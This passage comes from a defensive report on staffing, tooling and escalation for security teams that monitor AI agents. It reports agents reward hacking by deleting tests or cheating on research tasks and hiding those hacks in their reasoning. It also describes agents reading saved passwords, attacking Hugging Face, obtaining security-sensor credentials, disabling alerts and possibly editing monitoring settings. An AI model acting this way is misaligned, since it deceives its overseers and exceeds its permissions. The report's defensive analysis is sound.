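- Defenders did not monitor outgoing DNS traffic, the lookups that turn internet names into addresses, because they believed their parent organisation was doing it. The red team could use such traffic to communicate with its tools.
- The SOC could not change detection rules quickly, because several IT groups shared responsibility for the tools.
- Investigators could not take affected servers offline to copy them, because the agency had no process for doing so without disrupting its operations.

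The DNS mistake is a real example of the main risk of co-location, which is that each team assumes the other is handling something. The trouble with the servers is closer to the industrial case. An AI SOC could have the same problem if it needs to preserve the state of an agent that other departments depend on.

Organisational divisions only partly explain the red team's success. The agency also had weak passwords, short log retention and too few barriers between its networks, and analysts did not always review alerts from their security software. A single well-organised team could still have missed the attack under those conditions.

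In August 2026 CISA published a comparison of two more tests, in which the red team used similar methods against a government organisation and a water utility. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the utility's SOC isolated the first three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The government organisation never responded, which the red team confirmed by reading its SOC's emails.

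| | Government organisation | Water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Several SOCs with different tools, unable to see one another's alerts | A SOC that worked with engineering staff during the response |
| False alarms | Thousands, some rated as more severe than the real alerts | Staff knew what normal activity looked like |
| Authority | No written escalation procedures | Staff could act quickly |
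| First break-in | Undetected | Isolated within minutes |

The government organisation had received alerts about the attack. Cybersecurity Dive quotes CISA's finding that staff in different SOCs did not communicate with each other or with system owners. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that analysts looked at one genuine alert, could not work out who owned the system or what it did, and marked the alert as a false positive. The same could easily happen with agents, since many companies don't know who owns theirs.

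This is strong evidence against a separate AI SOC that cannot see the enterprise SOC's alerts or reach the people who own the agents. It is weaker evidence against specialisation. The government organisation's SOCs used different products of the same general kind, which suggests they did similar work for different parts of the organisation. The organisation had the drawbacks of separate teams, apparently without gaining much specialist knowledge.

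The comparison also covers only two organisations, which differed in several ways. The flood of false alarms might have hidden the attack from a single SOC too. The utility was also far from secure. Its SOC caught the first break-in, so its staff gave the red team access to a computer to let the test continue. The red team then gained full control of the network and reached every employee's email, although the SOC caught the team again when it tried to approach the plant's control network.

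Opinions differ on whether maturity explains the gap. CISA said the utility's response showed a "mature, proactive security posture". In IT Pro's *The perfect SOC*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says the difference had nothing to do with tools or maturity, and credits the utility's knowledge of normal behaviour and its approach to triage. *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, says the utility's success did not come from a bigger budget. Much of this disagreement is over what "maturity" means, since many people would count good triage and clear authority as signs of it. An organisation doesn't need to be rich to have these, and one that has them may do well with either one team or two.

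After the 2023 test, CISA recommended cross-training, cross-departmental projects and platforms that connect different tools. These measures are compatible with either merged or separate teams, and CISA didn't tell the agency to put everyone in one team. Once the red team had revealed itself, it began meeting weekly with senior technical staff, the SOC and system administrators. CISA reports that they responded measurably faster to known techniques and detected methods they had previously missed. This is the nearest thing in these tests to a before-and-after comparison, and the agency improved without a merger. But the red team was coaching the defenders throughout, so better communication between departments can explain only part of the improvement.

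## What skills are needed, and when is a separate team affordable?

CISA's advice to cross-train staff depends on analysts being able to learn much of one another's work. A company can give agent cases to its enterprise SOC if the analysts there can learn to handle them. Otherwise it needs specialists, and a company with few agent alerts may struggle to justify having them on duty day and night.

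### What a SOC analyst knows

*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) divides the response to a large ransomware attack into five tasks, all of which depend on knowing how attackers behave. Analysts decide whether odd events on several machines belong to one campaign, examine the affected files, work out what data was taken, identify the attacker's methods and recommend containment.

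The NICE Framework is NIST's catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity jobs. *NICE Framework v2.2.0*, a university's compilation of part of the catalogue, lists 106 statements for the incident response role, including knowledge of authentication tools and the stages of an attack, and skill in preserving evidence and containing malware. Of these, 61 also appear in the role that analyses data from defensive tools, 48 in digital forensics and only 22 in insider threat analysis. These counts are crude, because one statement may take a day to learn and another several years. Still, they suggest that incident responders get little preparation for judging actions that the actor had permission to take, which many cases involving AI agents require.

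*Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills that fade when an analyst stops using a particular tool from lasting ones, such as knowing how to approach an incident, which data to ask for and how to connect the evidence. The lasting skills should carry over to incidents involving AI agents. Hahn and colleagues also observe that junior analysts rely heavily on playbooks, which give step-by-step instructions for each type of incident. Few SOCs can have well-tested playbooks for misbehaving agents yet, so it makes sense to train senior analysts first.

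### What agent cases add

The most obvious difference is the amount of reading. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a collection of 169 transcripts in which AI agents cheat at research tasks. The median transcript has over a million characters and 264 commands, of which typically only one is the cheat. Reading a million characters at 250 words a minute would take about 11 hours. The researchers planted the cheating in 128 of the transcripts, so real cases may be easier or harder to spot.

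This kind of cheating is an example of reward hacking. Developers train and test models with scores that only approximate what people want, and a model reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way that nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the example of unit tests, which developers use as a stand-in for working code. The agent on the developer's Mac, whose task was to fix a failing test of the login page, could delete the test. Every remaining test would pass, but the login page would still be broken. A SOC analyst would have little reason to notice, since developers often delete tests. Reward hacking can also lead to an ordinary security incident, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to trick a scorer.

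Even specialists find some cases ambiguous. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that wrongly assumed they had the answers to a coding contest and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking but was not sure whether looking for answers that don't exist is cheating. In other cases, no single action shows that the agent is reward hacking. In one task in *BAITBENCH* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, and in all of them the evidence was in the course of the run and nothing was directly visible in the code.

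An analyst also has to know what the agent was meant to do, as with the flight-scheduling agent that tried to order computers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists the agent's instructions, tools and initial environment state among the things a reviewer needs, and describes missing context as the most common obstacle. Security training can mislead analysts here. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional security reporting assumes an attacker who exploits a weakness and an operator who suffers the harm, which doesn't fit a misaligned agent.

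Finally, the analyst has to judge the agent's stated reasons. In one experiment in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), AI judges read the reasoning that accompanied confirmed reward hacks. Two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, while a Llama model and a Gemma model hid nearly all of theirs. These were small models in a laboratory, so the percentages are weak evidence about the agents a company would use. But an analyst who closes a case because the transcript contains no admission could easily be wrong.

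### What existing staff can learn

Finding the source of an error in a long transcript is hard even for people with technical training. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students in computer science read failed agent runs averaging 156 steps. When two students read the same run, they chose the same step as the origin of the failure only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. They agreed 66% of the time on which of the cooperating agents was responsible.

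People seem to agree with each other more when software shows them where to look. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) asked three data scientists to check steps that an AI judge had already flagged as errors. Their agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three people who looked for errors step by step in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) scored 0.538 on a similar scale. The transcripts and questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

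Checking flagged steps is also much quicker. Reviewers took about 20 minutes per transcript of a customer-service agent and 30 minutes per transcript of a coding agent, whereas Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours for annotating a coding run in full. However, the reviewer may never see an error that the software missed.

The data scientists in *Counsel* had modest training. They studied guidelines, practised on sample transcripts and discussed their disagreements. All three then labelled the same 15 transcripts, which is about one working day for each. A SOC could copy this process and add habits recommended in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), such as reading about five turns on either side of an important moment and keeping notes on patterns.

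Hahn and colleagues offer another useful training format. They gave 25 university students a service ticket, a network diagram and a list of who could access what, and had them request any further evidence. In the first scenario, the students also had to explain each request. Many found the signs of the attack well within the time allowed. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the students learned more than they would have from ordinary training. A SOC could still run the same exercise with an agent's transcript as part of the evidence.

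| What an agent case requires | Closest existing SOC skill | How a company could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a long transcript | Searching logs and building a timeline | A few days of training, with software to flag steps |
| Knowing the task and setting | Knowing what is normal for a user | The agent's instructions and its owner's name attached to each alert |
| Recognising reward hacking | Little that is directly comparable | Worked examples for the obvious kinds, a specialist for disputed ones |
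| Judging the agent's stated reasons | Checking a person's story against the logs | Training to verify the agent's actions, a specialist to explain the model's tendencies |

The table's time estimates and division of work are judgements, because none of these studies tested SOC analysts. *Counsel* used people with over ten years of data science experience. The reviewers in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) were software engineers who used coding agents every day, and even they rejected more of the examples involving subjective kinds of reward hacking. An analyst who has never written software would probably need longer.

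NIST also seems to regard much of this knowledge as an extension of existing jobs. Its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) introduced a list of 90 knowledge and skill statements for AI security, 52 of which were not newly drafted. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, NIST says it will also add AI statements to existing and new work roles. But the AI security list covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is broader than investigating an agent that has misbehaved.

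### The cost of a staffed seat

Even if specialists are better at agent cases, a company has to pay them while they wait for alerts. The calculations below use illustrative inputs, which a company should replace with its own.

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. If a full-time employee provides 34 productive hours a week after leave, sickness, training and meetings, the seat requires 168 ÷ 34, or about five people. Two seats require ten, and a company may well want two so that one analyst can take a break or ask the other for a second opinion.

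Suppose the team gets seven alerts a day, roughly what OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced in early 2026, and each takes 24 minutes. That is 168 minutes of work a day, so one seat staffed around the clock would be busy 12% of the time. With two seats, each would be busy about 6% of the time.

The result depends heavily on how much reading an alert requires. If every case needed a two-hour review, seven alerts a day would fill 58% of a seat. To keep one seat busy half the time, a company would need about 30 alerts a day at 24 minutes each, or six at two hours each. Specialists can do other work between alerts, such as testing monitors or reviewing new agents, but most of that work doesn't need to be done overnight.

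A team that works only office hours is far cheaper. Staffing one seat for 40 hours a week takes 1.2 people. But if alerts arrive evenly through the week, 76% of them will arrive when nobody is there.

### One queue or two

Companies with more alerts have to consider waiting times as well as idle time. With separate teams, an alert can wait for a busy specialist while a SOC analyst in the next room has nothing to do. A shared queue avoids this, and the Erlang C formula, which telephone companies have long used to plan staffing, estimates how much time it saves. It uses these quantities:

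- λ is the average number of alerts that arrive per hour.
- μ is the number of alerts one analyst can handle per hour.
- c is the number of analysts on duty.
- A is λ ÷ μ, the average number of analysts the work keeps busy. It must be smaller than c, or the queue grows without limit.
- S is the sum of A^k ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to c − 1, where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1.
- X is (A^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − A).
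- P is the probability that a new alert has to wait.
- W is the average wait in hours, including the alerts that don't wait at all.

The formula is then:

P = X ÷ (S + X)

W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

Suppose the enterprise SOC and the AI SOC each have two analysts on duty, each SOC receives four alerts an hour, and each alert takes an analyst 24 minutes. An analyst can handle 2.5 alerts an hour, so A is 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. S is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and X is 1.28 × 5 = 6.4. The probability that an alert has to wait is 6.4 ÷ 9, or 71%, and the average wait is 0.71 ÷ (5 − 4) hours, or about 43 minutes.

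If the company combines the two desks, four analysts share eight alerts an hour, and the average wait falls to about 18 minutes without extra staff. But an analyst who handles both kinds of alert may be slower than a specialist, and when desks are this busy, a small loss of speed makes the wait much longer.

| Arrangement | Minutes per alert | Share of time each analyst is busy | Average wait | Average time until the alert is finished |
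|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate desks of two | 24 | 80% | 43 minutes | 67 minutes |
| One desk of four | 24 | 80% | 18 minutes | 42 minutes |
| One desk of four, 5% slower | 25.2 | 84% | 26 minutes | 52 minutes |
| One desk of four, 10% slower | 26.4 | 88% | 41 minutes | 68 minutes |

If generalists are 10% slower on agent cases, the gain disappears. There is no good measurement of how much slower they are, but a 10% difference between two people doing the same job would be unremarkable.

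The calculation assumes that alerts arrive at random and have equal priority, that any analyst can handle any alert, and that many alerts take a short time to handle while a few take very long. Agent alerts may come in bursts, because one bad setting can affect fifty agents at once, and bursts make waits longer under either arrangement. SOCs also handle urgent alerts first, so in a shared queue a serious agent alert could get attention sooner than the calculated average, while a minor one might wait for hours behind phishing emails.

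The desks in this example get 192 alerts a day between them, half of them about agents, which is far more than most companies are likely to see. In a more modest case, an enterprise SOC with two analysts on duty gets four ordinary alerts an hour, and the company's agents add seven a day.

| Choice | Extra staff | Average wait for ordinary alerts | Average wait for agent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
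| Add agent alerts to the SOC's queue | None | 67 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Open a separate desk with one seat | 5 | 43 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Add agent alerts and one seat to the SOC | 5 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Without extra staff, integration would increase everyone's wait by more than half for just seven more alerts a day, because the SOC was already busy. If the company can afford five more people, placing them in the SOC is better for nearly everyone. Even if every alert then took 10% longer to handle, the average wait would be only about nine minutes. A separate desk would get to agent alerts three minutes sooner, but that would rarely justify leaving ordinary alerts to wait 43 minutes. A separate desk would make more sense if its specialists reached much better verdicts, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

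### Partial cross-training and specialists on call

A company can cross-train only some of its staff. *Minimising Numbers of Losses and Abandonments in Small Call Centres* (2023) cites simulations by Wallace and Whitt in which limited cross-training was almost as efficient as teaching every employee every skill. This works because a few people who can work on either queue are enough to help whichever one is longer, and the others can remain specialists.

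For a SOC, this could mean training one or two analysts on each shift to read transcripts. They would take agent alerts first and ordinary alerts the rest of the time. The result comes from call centres, where staff can easily redirect a customer with the wrong kind of question. In a SOC, the analyst who opens an alert has to recognise that an agent is involved, so every analyst needs at least enough training to do that.

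*Dynamic Skill-Based Routing for Call Centers with Transfers* (2026) cites work by Armony showing that, in very large queueing systems with one kind of customer, giving each case to the fastest free person is close to optimal. A SOC shift is far smaller and handles several kinds of alert. If its only specialist takes every agent alert, even trivial ones, that person may be busy when a serious one arrives. A shift leader may do better by keeping the specialist for difficult cases.

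The other intermediate option is for the SOC to triage agent alerts and call a specialist when it needs one. At seven alerts a day, about 37 of the 49 alerts each week would arrive outside office hours. If the SOC passed on one in ten, the on-call specialist would get about four calls outside office hours each week. Four specialists could each be on call one week in four and do other work during the day. If the SOC passed on half, there would be about 19 such calls a week, and the company would probably need a night shift or better triage.

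Handing over a case also takes time. If a SOC analyst spends six minutes on an alert before passing it to a specialist who needs the usual 24 minutes, the case uses 25% more staff time. If only one alert in four is handed over, the average increase across all alerts is about 6%. On-call specialists therefore work best when the SOC can settle most cases itself. The serious risk is that the SOC settles a case it should have passed on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

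### An AI assistant in a university SOC

These calculations assume that people do the triage. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how an AI assistant changes triage in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built the assistant around the SOC's existing routine. The assistant read a ticket, searched the logs, looked up suspicious addresses, identified the device's owner and drafted a report. It could not change anything on the network, and an analyst still had to close the ticket.

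Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least some of its text in 91% of their final reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. In about a third of cases, they deleted the recommended action and filed the report without one.

Local knowledge explains some of this gap. Of the 40 alerts the assistant called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same type of network tunnel. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels, but none of the assistant's tools contained that fact. The assistant also once invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

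At first, analysts tried the assistant on just three tickets in over four weeks because they could not easily check its claims. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which brought the trial's largest shift in adoption. In the last four recorded weeks, the assistant handled nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

The assistant's three heaviest users closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, and Banstola and colleagues estimate that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time. This figure is rough because it relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long they took without help, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. The researchers were also evaluating a tool they had built. However, the assistant ran mostly on a small model that fits on a single machine, and a stronger model might have done better.

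Other tests found large gains on ordinary security alerts. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports that analysts with Microsoft's agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work and that their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, but the trial was randomised, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the field study. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an automated investigator caught 97% of real incidents and correctly dismissed 73% of false alarms. It gives typical ranges for experienced analysts of 85% to 90% and 70% to 80%, respectively.

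### How automated triage changes the calculation

If an assistant saved 30% to 50% of the time on each alert, the average wait at two separate desks with two analysts each would fall from 43 minutes to between two and eight minutes. Combining the desks would then save only about two to five minutes, so automation would remove most of the advantage of a shared queue.

But it doesn't make a separate team more affordable, because a seat still needs five people, however little they have to do. With seven alerts a day at 12 minutes each, one seat would be busy for 6% of the time instead of 12%. The main saving would come from leaving the seat empty at night and relying on software to call someone when needed.

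That could work if the software filters well. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts are genuine. At the accuracy reported in *SIR-Bench*, the software would pass on nearly all 5 along with about 25 false alarms, so a person would see about 30 alerts instead of 100. But those results are for problems such as password guessing and unauthorised access, and agent transcripts may be harder to filter. In *Counsel*, people agreed with the best AI judge about where an error occurred 88% of the time, but with its explanation only 65%. In *LongRCA Bench*, the best automated method found the exact origin of a failure in 24% of runs. Both studies used cheaper or older models than the best now available, so current systems probably do better.

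For now, software seems more useful for finding the relevant part of a transcript than for deciding what it means. This favours a SOC with a few cross-trained analysts, since the software does much of the reading that would take them hours. They would still need someone to call when the software's explanation looks doubtful.

Alerts could also increase faster than software reduces the work of handling them. If a company's agent alerts rose from seven to 60 a day, one seat would be busy half the time even at 12 minutes per alert, and a separate team would be much easier to justify.

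## Which tools and records can the two teams share?

An analyst investigating an AI agent needs both the transcript and the telemetry, however the company divides the work. These usually sit in different systems. Matching them by hand is slow, especially when one machine has run dozens of agents that day. Software can do most of the matching if the company records a few details each time an agent starts.

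### How to join a transcript to telemetry

Each agent needs its own identity. If fifty agents share an account, telemetry cannot show which one opened a file. OpenAI's agents shared a login to the package server, and OpenAI removed that login from new research work during the July repair. In June 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) announced a feature that uses an open standard called SPIFFE to give every agent an identity other systems can verify cryptographically. When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, information about the agent's owner and caller is sent with it.

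A run number separates one task from another, since the same agent may work on twenty tasks at once. The program that starts the agent creates the number, writes it on every event in the transcript and passes it to any sub-agents. Products don't all number the same thing. In CrowdStrike's product documentation page *Next-Gen SIEM*, the "trace ID" identifies a single request. One task can involve hundreds of requests, so a company would probably also want a number for the whole run.

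The record also needs a named human owner who can explain what the task was for. Keeping the name in a central list of agents and looking it up there is the easiest way to keep it correct when people change jobs.

The clocks on both teams' systems have to agree. Harvard's *Best Practices* for logging tells departments to set every system's clock from the university's time servers so that timelines match. An agent can run several commands in a minute, so if one clock is a minute slow, a file may seem to open before the agent decided to open it. Software should also sort events by when they happened, not when they arrived. The two times are 1.5 seconds apart in a sample event that CrowdStrike publishes.

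Both kinds of record need a common event format that uses the same field names for the same things. The word "agent" causes confusion because security staff have long used it for the monitoring program installed on a computer. In CrowdStrike's *Deploy Falcon Endpoint Collector*, for example, the field "agent_id" identifies the CrowdStrike sensor. Anyone who mistook it for an AI agent's ID would treat all the AI agents on a machine as one.

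Suppose the coding agent on the developer's Mac reads the password file by running a separate command. Elastic's rule would miss that read. The invented records below show what joining them adds.

| Field | Transcript alone | Telemetry alone | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 14:02:07 | 14:02:08 | Command issued at 14:02:07, file opened at 14:02:08 |
| Identity | login-fixer | dreyes | Agent login-fixer, working in the account dreyes |
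| Run | 7731 | None | 7731 |
| Owner | None | None | Dana Reyes, from the list of agents |
| Machine | MAC-0417 | MAC-0417 | MAC-0417 |
| Process number | 8841 | 8846, started by 8841 | 8846, started by the agent |
| Action | Decided to read saved logins because the test account was locked | A file-reading command opened Firefox's password file | Both |
| Next ten minutes | The agent tried a password on the login page | No connection to an outside server | Both |

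The software finds the machine and then the process number, which the operating system gives to each running program. Process 8841 is the agent, and telemetry shows that it started process 8846, so the file access belongs to run 7731. The times must also match because computers reuse process numbers. CrowdStrike's network records allow a similar match because they include the sensor's number, the machine's name and the process that contacted the AI service.

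The chain of process numbers linking an action to the agent can break. If the agent schedules a script for midnight, the operating system will start the script, so the process numbers won't lead back to the agent. If the agent logs in to another server, that server has its own process numbers, and the account may be the only link. If the agent shares that account with a developer, the account does little to show which of them acted.

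### Logging standards

OpenTelemetry is the closest thing to a common standard. It is an open format for sending logs and traces, which record the timed steps of a job, from one product to another. Claude Code can send OpenTelemetry events for tool calls, model requests, prompts and permission decisions. Elastic converts these into searchable fields, though it still labels this connection a technical preview. CrowdStrike also accepts OpenTelemetry data and can filter out everything unrelated to AI.

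A transcript in a standard format may still be incomplete. Fiddler, whose software tracks what agents do, warns that Claude Code's traces are in beta and may change between versions. The spans in these traces also leave out the model's responses and the inputs and outputs of its tools, so an analyst with only the spans would know that the agent had used a tool but not what it had asked the tool to do. A company should therefore test what it receives before it promises its SOC "full agent logs".

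An enterprise security team can collect data from AI agents itself. Elastic's security team, for example, collects data from two Anthropic agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, on employees' machines. The data goes through a single gateway that authenticates each sender.

Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The preliminary draft from December 2025 is still the latest version. In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order that directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

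The draft gives logging its highest priority. It recommends monitoring AI traffic separately from other network traffic, so that analysts can easily see whether a person or an AI system started an activity. It also recommends tracking the actions that AI systems take, considering ways to protect logs from tampering, and putting AI-related incident reports in their own category. A single SOC could do all of this by labelling its records, so these recommendations are not a reason to create a second team.

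*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency, suggests "control incident" as one of those categories. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem because it has taken significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This differs from a cybersecurity incident, where a system or its information is the target. Prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, since an attacker gave the instruction. An analyst often won't know at first whether anyone instructed the action, so a shared case system needs a "cause unknown" option. It should also let a case belong to both categories, as the attack on Hugging Face would.

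Neither document settles field names. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI, which could lead it to update its log-management guide. It may also develop common concepts for tracing what AI systems do. Companies that build on today's formats should expect to revise them.

### Agent detection in security products

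Vendors now sell agent monitoring as part of the products that many enterprise SOCs already use. According to CrowdStrike's *AIDR Overview*, its AI detection and response product collects prompts, responses, and user and device details from browsers, applications, network gateways and agents. Detectors check this data for prompt injection, malicious web addresses, tampered tool descriptions, passwords and personal data, among other things. For each detector, the customer can choose to record a match, alter the text or block the request. The results also go to CrowdStrike's SIEM.

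These detectors mostly look for attackers and leaks. None seems designed to recognise, for example, an agent that deletes a failing test. In November CrowdStrike announced a feature that learns the normal behaviour of each agent and its owner and flags departures even when the agent has broken no rule. CrowdStrike listed it for the fourth quarter, not as already available. The feature adds the agent's risk to its owner's score in the SIEM, so analysts will need to check whether the agent or the owner caused a rise.

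Where a product collects its data also affects what it can detect. CrowdStrike's *Claude Code Collector* uses hooks, which let another program check a prompt or tool call before Claude Code continues. CrowdStrike says hooks miss the model's response and can't catch every action. Network inspection misses a model that runs on the computer. A sensor on the computer can record files and programs, but it needs the other sources to connect them to a prompt. CrowdStrike sells all three methods together, so it has an interest in pointing out these gaps, but they would exist with any vendor.

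Default settings can leave out the most useful part of the record. CrowdStrike's endpoint collector normally analyses only what the user typed and the assistant's immediate reply, and skips the agent's intermediate steps. On the developer's Mac, it would probably capture the request to fix the test but not the decision to open the password file. Customers can change the setting, though CrowdStrike warns that this significantly increases data volume and cost.

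### Reasons not to share everything

Transcripts can contain employees' personal details, customers' documents and, at an AI developer, research secrets. Redaction can leave some of this information readable. In CrowdStrike's sample event, which uses fictional people, the product replaces names and an email address in the latest message. An earlier message still contains a social security number, apparently because the product checked only the latest one. The event also keeps the original text of the redacted message, so anyone with access to the full event could read all of these details.

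Storage costs depend heavily on how a company collects transcripts. Suppose its agents complete 1,000 runs a day, each with a transcript of about one megabyte (a million characters). Storing each transcript once takes about one gigabyte a day, which is cheap. But an agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with every request. If a run has 264 requests and the conversation grows steadily, the average request contains about half the transcript, so a tool that logs every request in full will store about 130 megabytes per run, or 130 gigabytes a day. Agents often shorten long conversations, so the real figure would be lower, but the repeated text could still be expensive in a SIEM that charges by volume. A 2,000-character summary of each run would take two megabytes a day.

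### Workable limits

The simplest limit is to send only alerts and short summaries to the SIEM. A useful summary contains the agent, run number, owner, severity and rule that fired, with a link to the transcript. CrowdStrike offers a similar reduced version of each event, which shows which detectors fired but omits the prompt, the response, the source address and any sensitive values detected. CrowdStrike's *Get Started with AIDR* describes separate roles for reading full and reduced events. Even the platform's general administrator gets only the reduced version by default. A company should check whether administrators can give themselves the role that reads full events.

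Analysts can then open full transcripts case by case by entering a case number and a reason. Each request gives access to one run for, say, eight hours. Analysts shouldn't have to wait for a manager's approval overnight, so the system could open the transcript immediately and have someone review the decision the next day. Where research secrets are involved, the company can restrict access to a few named people, but at least one of them has to be on call.

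The system should also log who reads each transcript, when and for which case. SOC staff shouldn't be able to edit that log. A privacy officer or auditor could check a sample each month and ask about any transcript that someone opened without a case.

Full transcripts can stay in cheaper storage outside the SIEM, but the company shouldn't delete them too soon. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the package server 69 days before OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents. A company that kept transcripts for only 30 days would have deleted the earliest relevant ones by then.

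The AI SOC doesn't need all of the enterprise SOC's telemetry either, since much of it concerns employees who have nothing to do with agents. It could have standing access to records from the machines and accounts that agents use, and request other records when a specific case requires them. This is another reason to label AI traffic separately.

### When shared monitoring fails

Sharing tools makes records easier to join, but it creates a single point of failure. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If both teams rely on one sensor, a similar fault could leave them without data at once.

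An agent might also cause the failure. Axios reported that agents at OpenAI obtained credentials for the company's security sensors. OpenAI's technical report recommends overlapping, independent controls and assumes that models may attack the control environment itself. The obvious precaution for a company that runs agents is to keep the sensors' credentials out of any system an agent can reach. The same precaution applies to monitoring settings. CrowdStrike's Claude Code collector depends on a block of text in Claude Code's settings file, and an agent that could edit the file might be able to remove the block.

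Some records should be kept outside the main platform. For example, a network gateway could copy its logs to append-only storage under an account that the SIEM's administrators don't control. If an agent switched off the sensor on its machine, there would still be a record of its connections through the gateway.

An agent with access to the company's chat service might be able to delete an alert there or turn alerts off, as an OpenAI agent did when it misread an instruction about Slack. Urgent alerts should go through a paging service that agents can't log in to. The company also needs an alarm that pages someone when a sensor stops reporting.

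A sensor can keep reporting and still miss things, so the company has to test it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise operators to test their own monitors by attacking them and, after an incident, to check that monitors and logging work before restarting agents. The agencies also suggest canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent is outside its permitted area. A fake password file that no task requires is easy to set up, and its alert can go to the pager without passing through the SIEM.

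### Monitors built on the same model

An AI-assisted SOC may use the same model family as the agents it monitors, as OpenAI's March monitoring system did. A related model may be good at recognising the agents' usual behaviour, but it may also be misled by the same false justification or hidden instruction. Megas and colleagues note that a flaw in one model may also exist in its predecessors, so switching to an older version might not help.

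A second monitor is valuable only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20 of 200 harmful transcripts. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss about 10% of the 20 that the first missed, so about two will get past both. If the second misses half of those 20, ten will get through. If both miss the same 20, all 20 will get through.

Two monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 2% of 10,000 harmless transcripts, analysts get between 200 and 400 false alarms, depending on how many transcripts both monitors flag. A company can measure how often both monitors miss the same attack by running them on synthetic attacks like those GovAI recommends. A model from another developer is more likely to make different mistakes, but may not, since developers train on much of the same public text.

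Shared memory can also make separate investigations less independent. In September CrowdStrike described AI investigators that share one persistent memory, so each can use what the others learn. That should help with an attack that crosses several systems. But if one investigator wrongly concludes that an agent's odd behaviour is normal, the others may start from the same mistake. For serious cases, it would be sensible to have a person or a monitor without access to that memory check the original records.

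### Independent tools and separate teams

Independent tools are a different thing from a separate team, and an organisation can have either without the other.

| | Shared tools | Independent tools |
|---|---|---|
| One team | Records are easy to join, but one fault can blind the whole team | The team has a second source of evidence if the main platform fails |
| Two teams | Each team has its own manager, but one fault can blind both | A single fault is less likely to affect both teams, but cases are harder to join |

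If both teams read the same sensor's data in the same SIEM, the second team can't notice something that the sensor failed to record. It could still interpret an alert differently, which might have helped at OpenAI in June, but executives might wrongly assume that each team would catch whatever the other missed.

For most companies, one team with a few independent tools is probably better value than two teams. A protected copy of the gateway logs, a decoy file and a separate pager cost far less than the five people needed to staff another seat around the clock. The existing SOC can run all three, as long as its everyday administrator accounts can't change the copied logs or switch off the pager.

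## Who is called about an alert, and who may stop the agent?

A separate pager is useful only if the person who answers it is allowed to act. An escalation path is a set of rules for who receives an alert first, whom that person calls next, and who may pause an agent, isolate a system or restart the work. A company needs one wherever it puts its AI SOC, though some arrangements make it longer.

### The parts of an escalation path

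Escalation starts with a severity level, which decides how quickly someone has to look at the alert. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend clear criteria and severity scores for control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits. They recommend the same for near-misses, which stop short of a control incident but carry a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so each organisation has to write its own scale. One possible scale follows.

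| Level | Example | Who gets a call at night | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent retries a blocked command and then gives up | Nobody, and someone reviews it the next working day | None |
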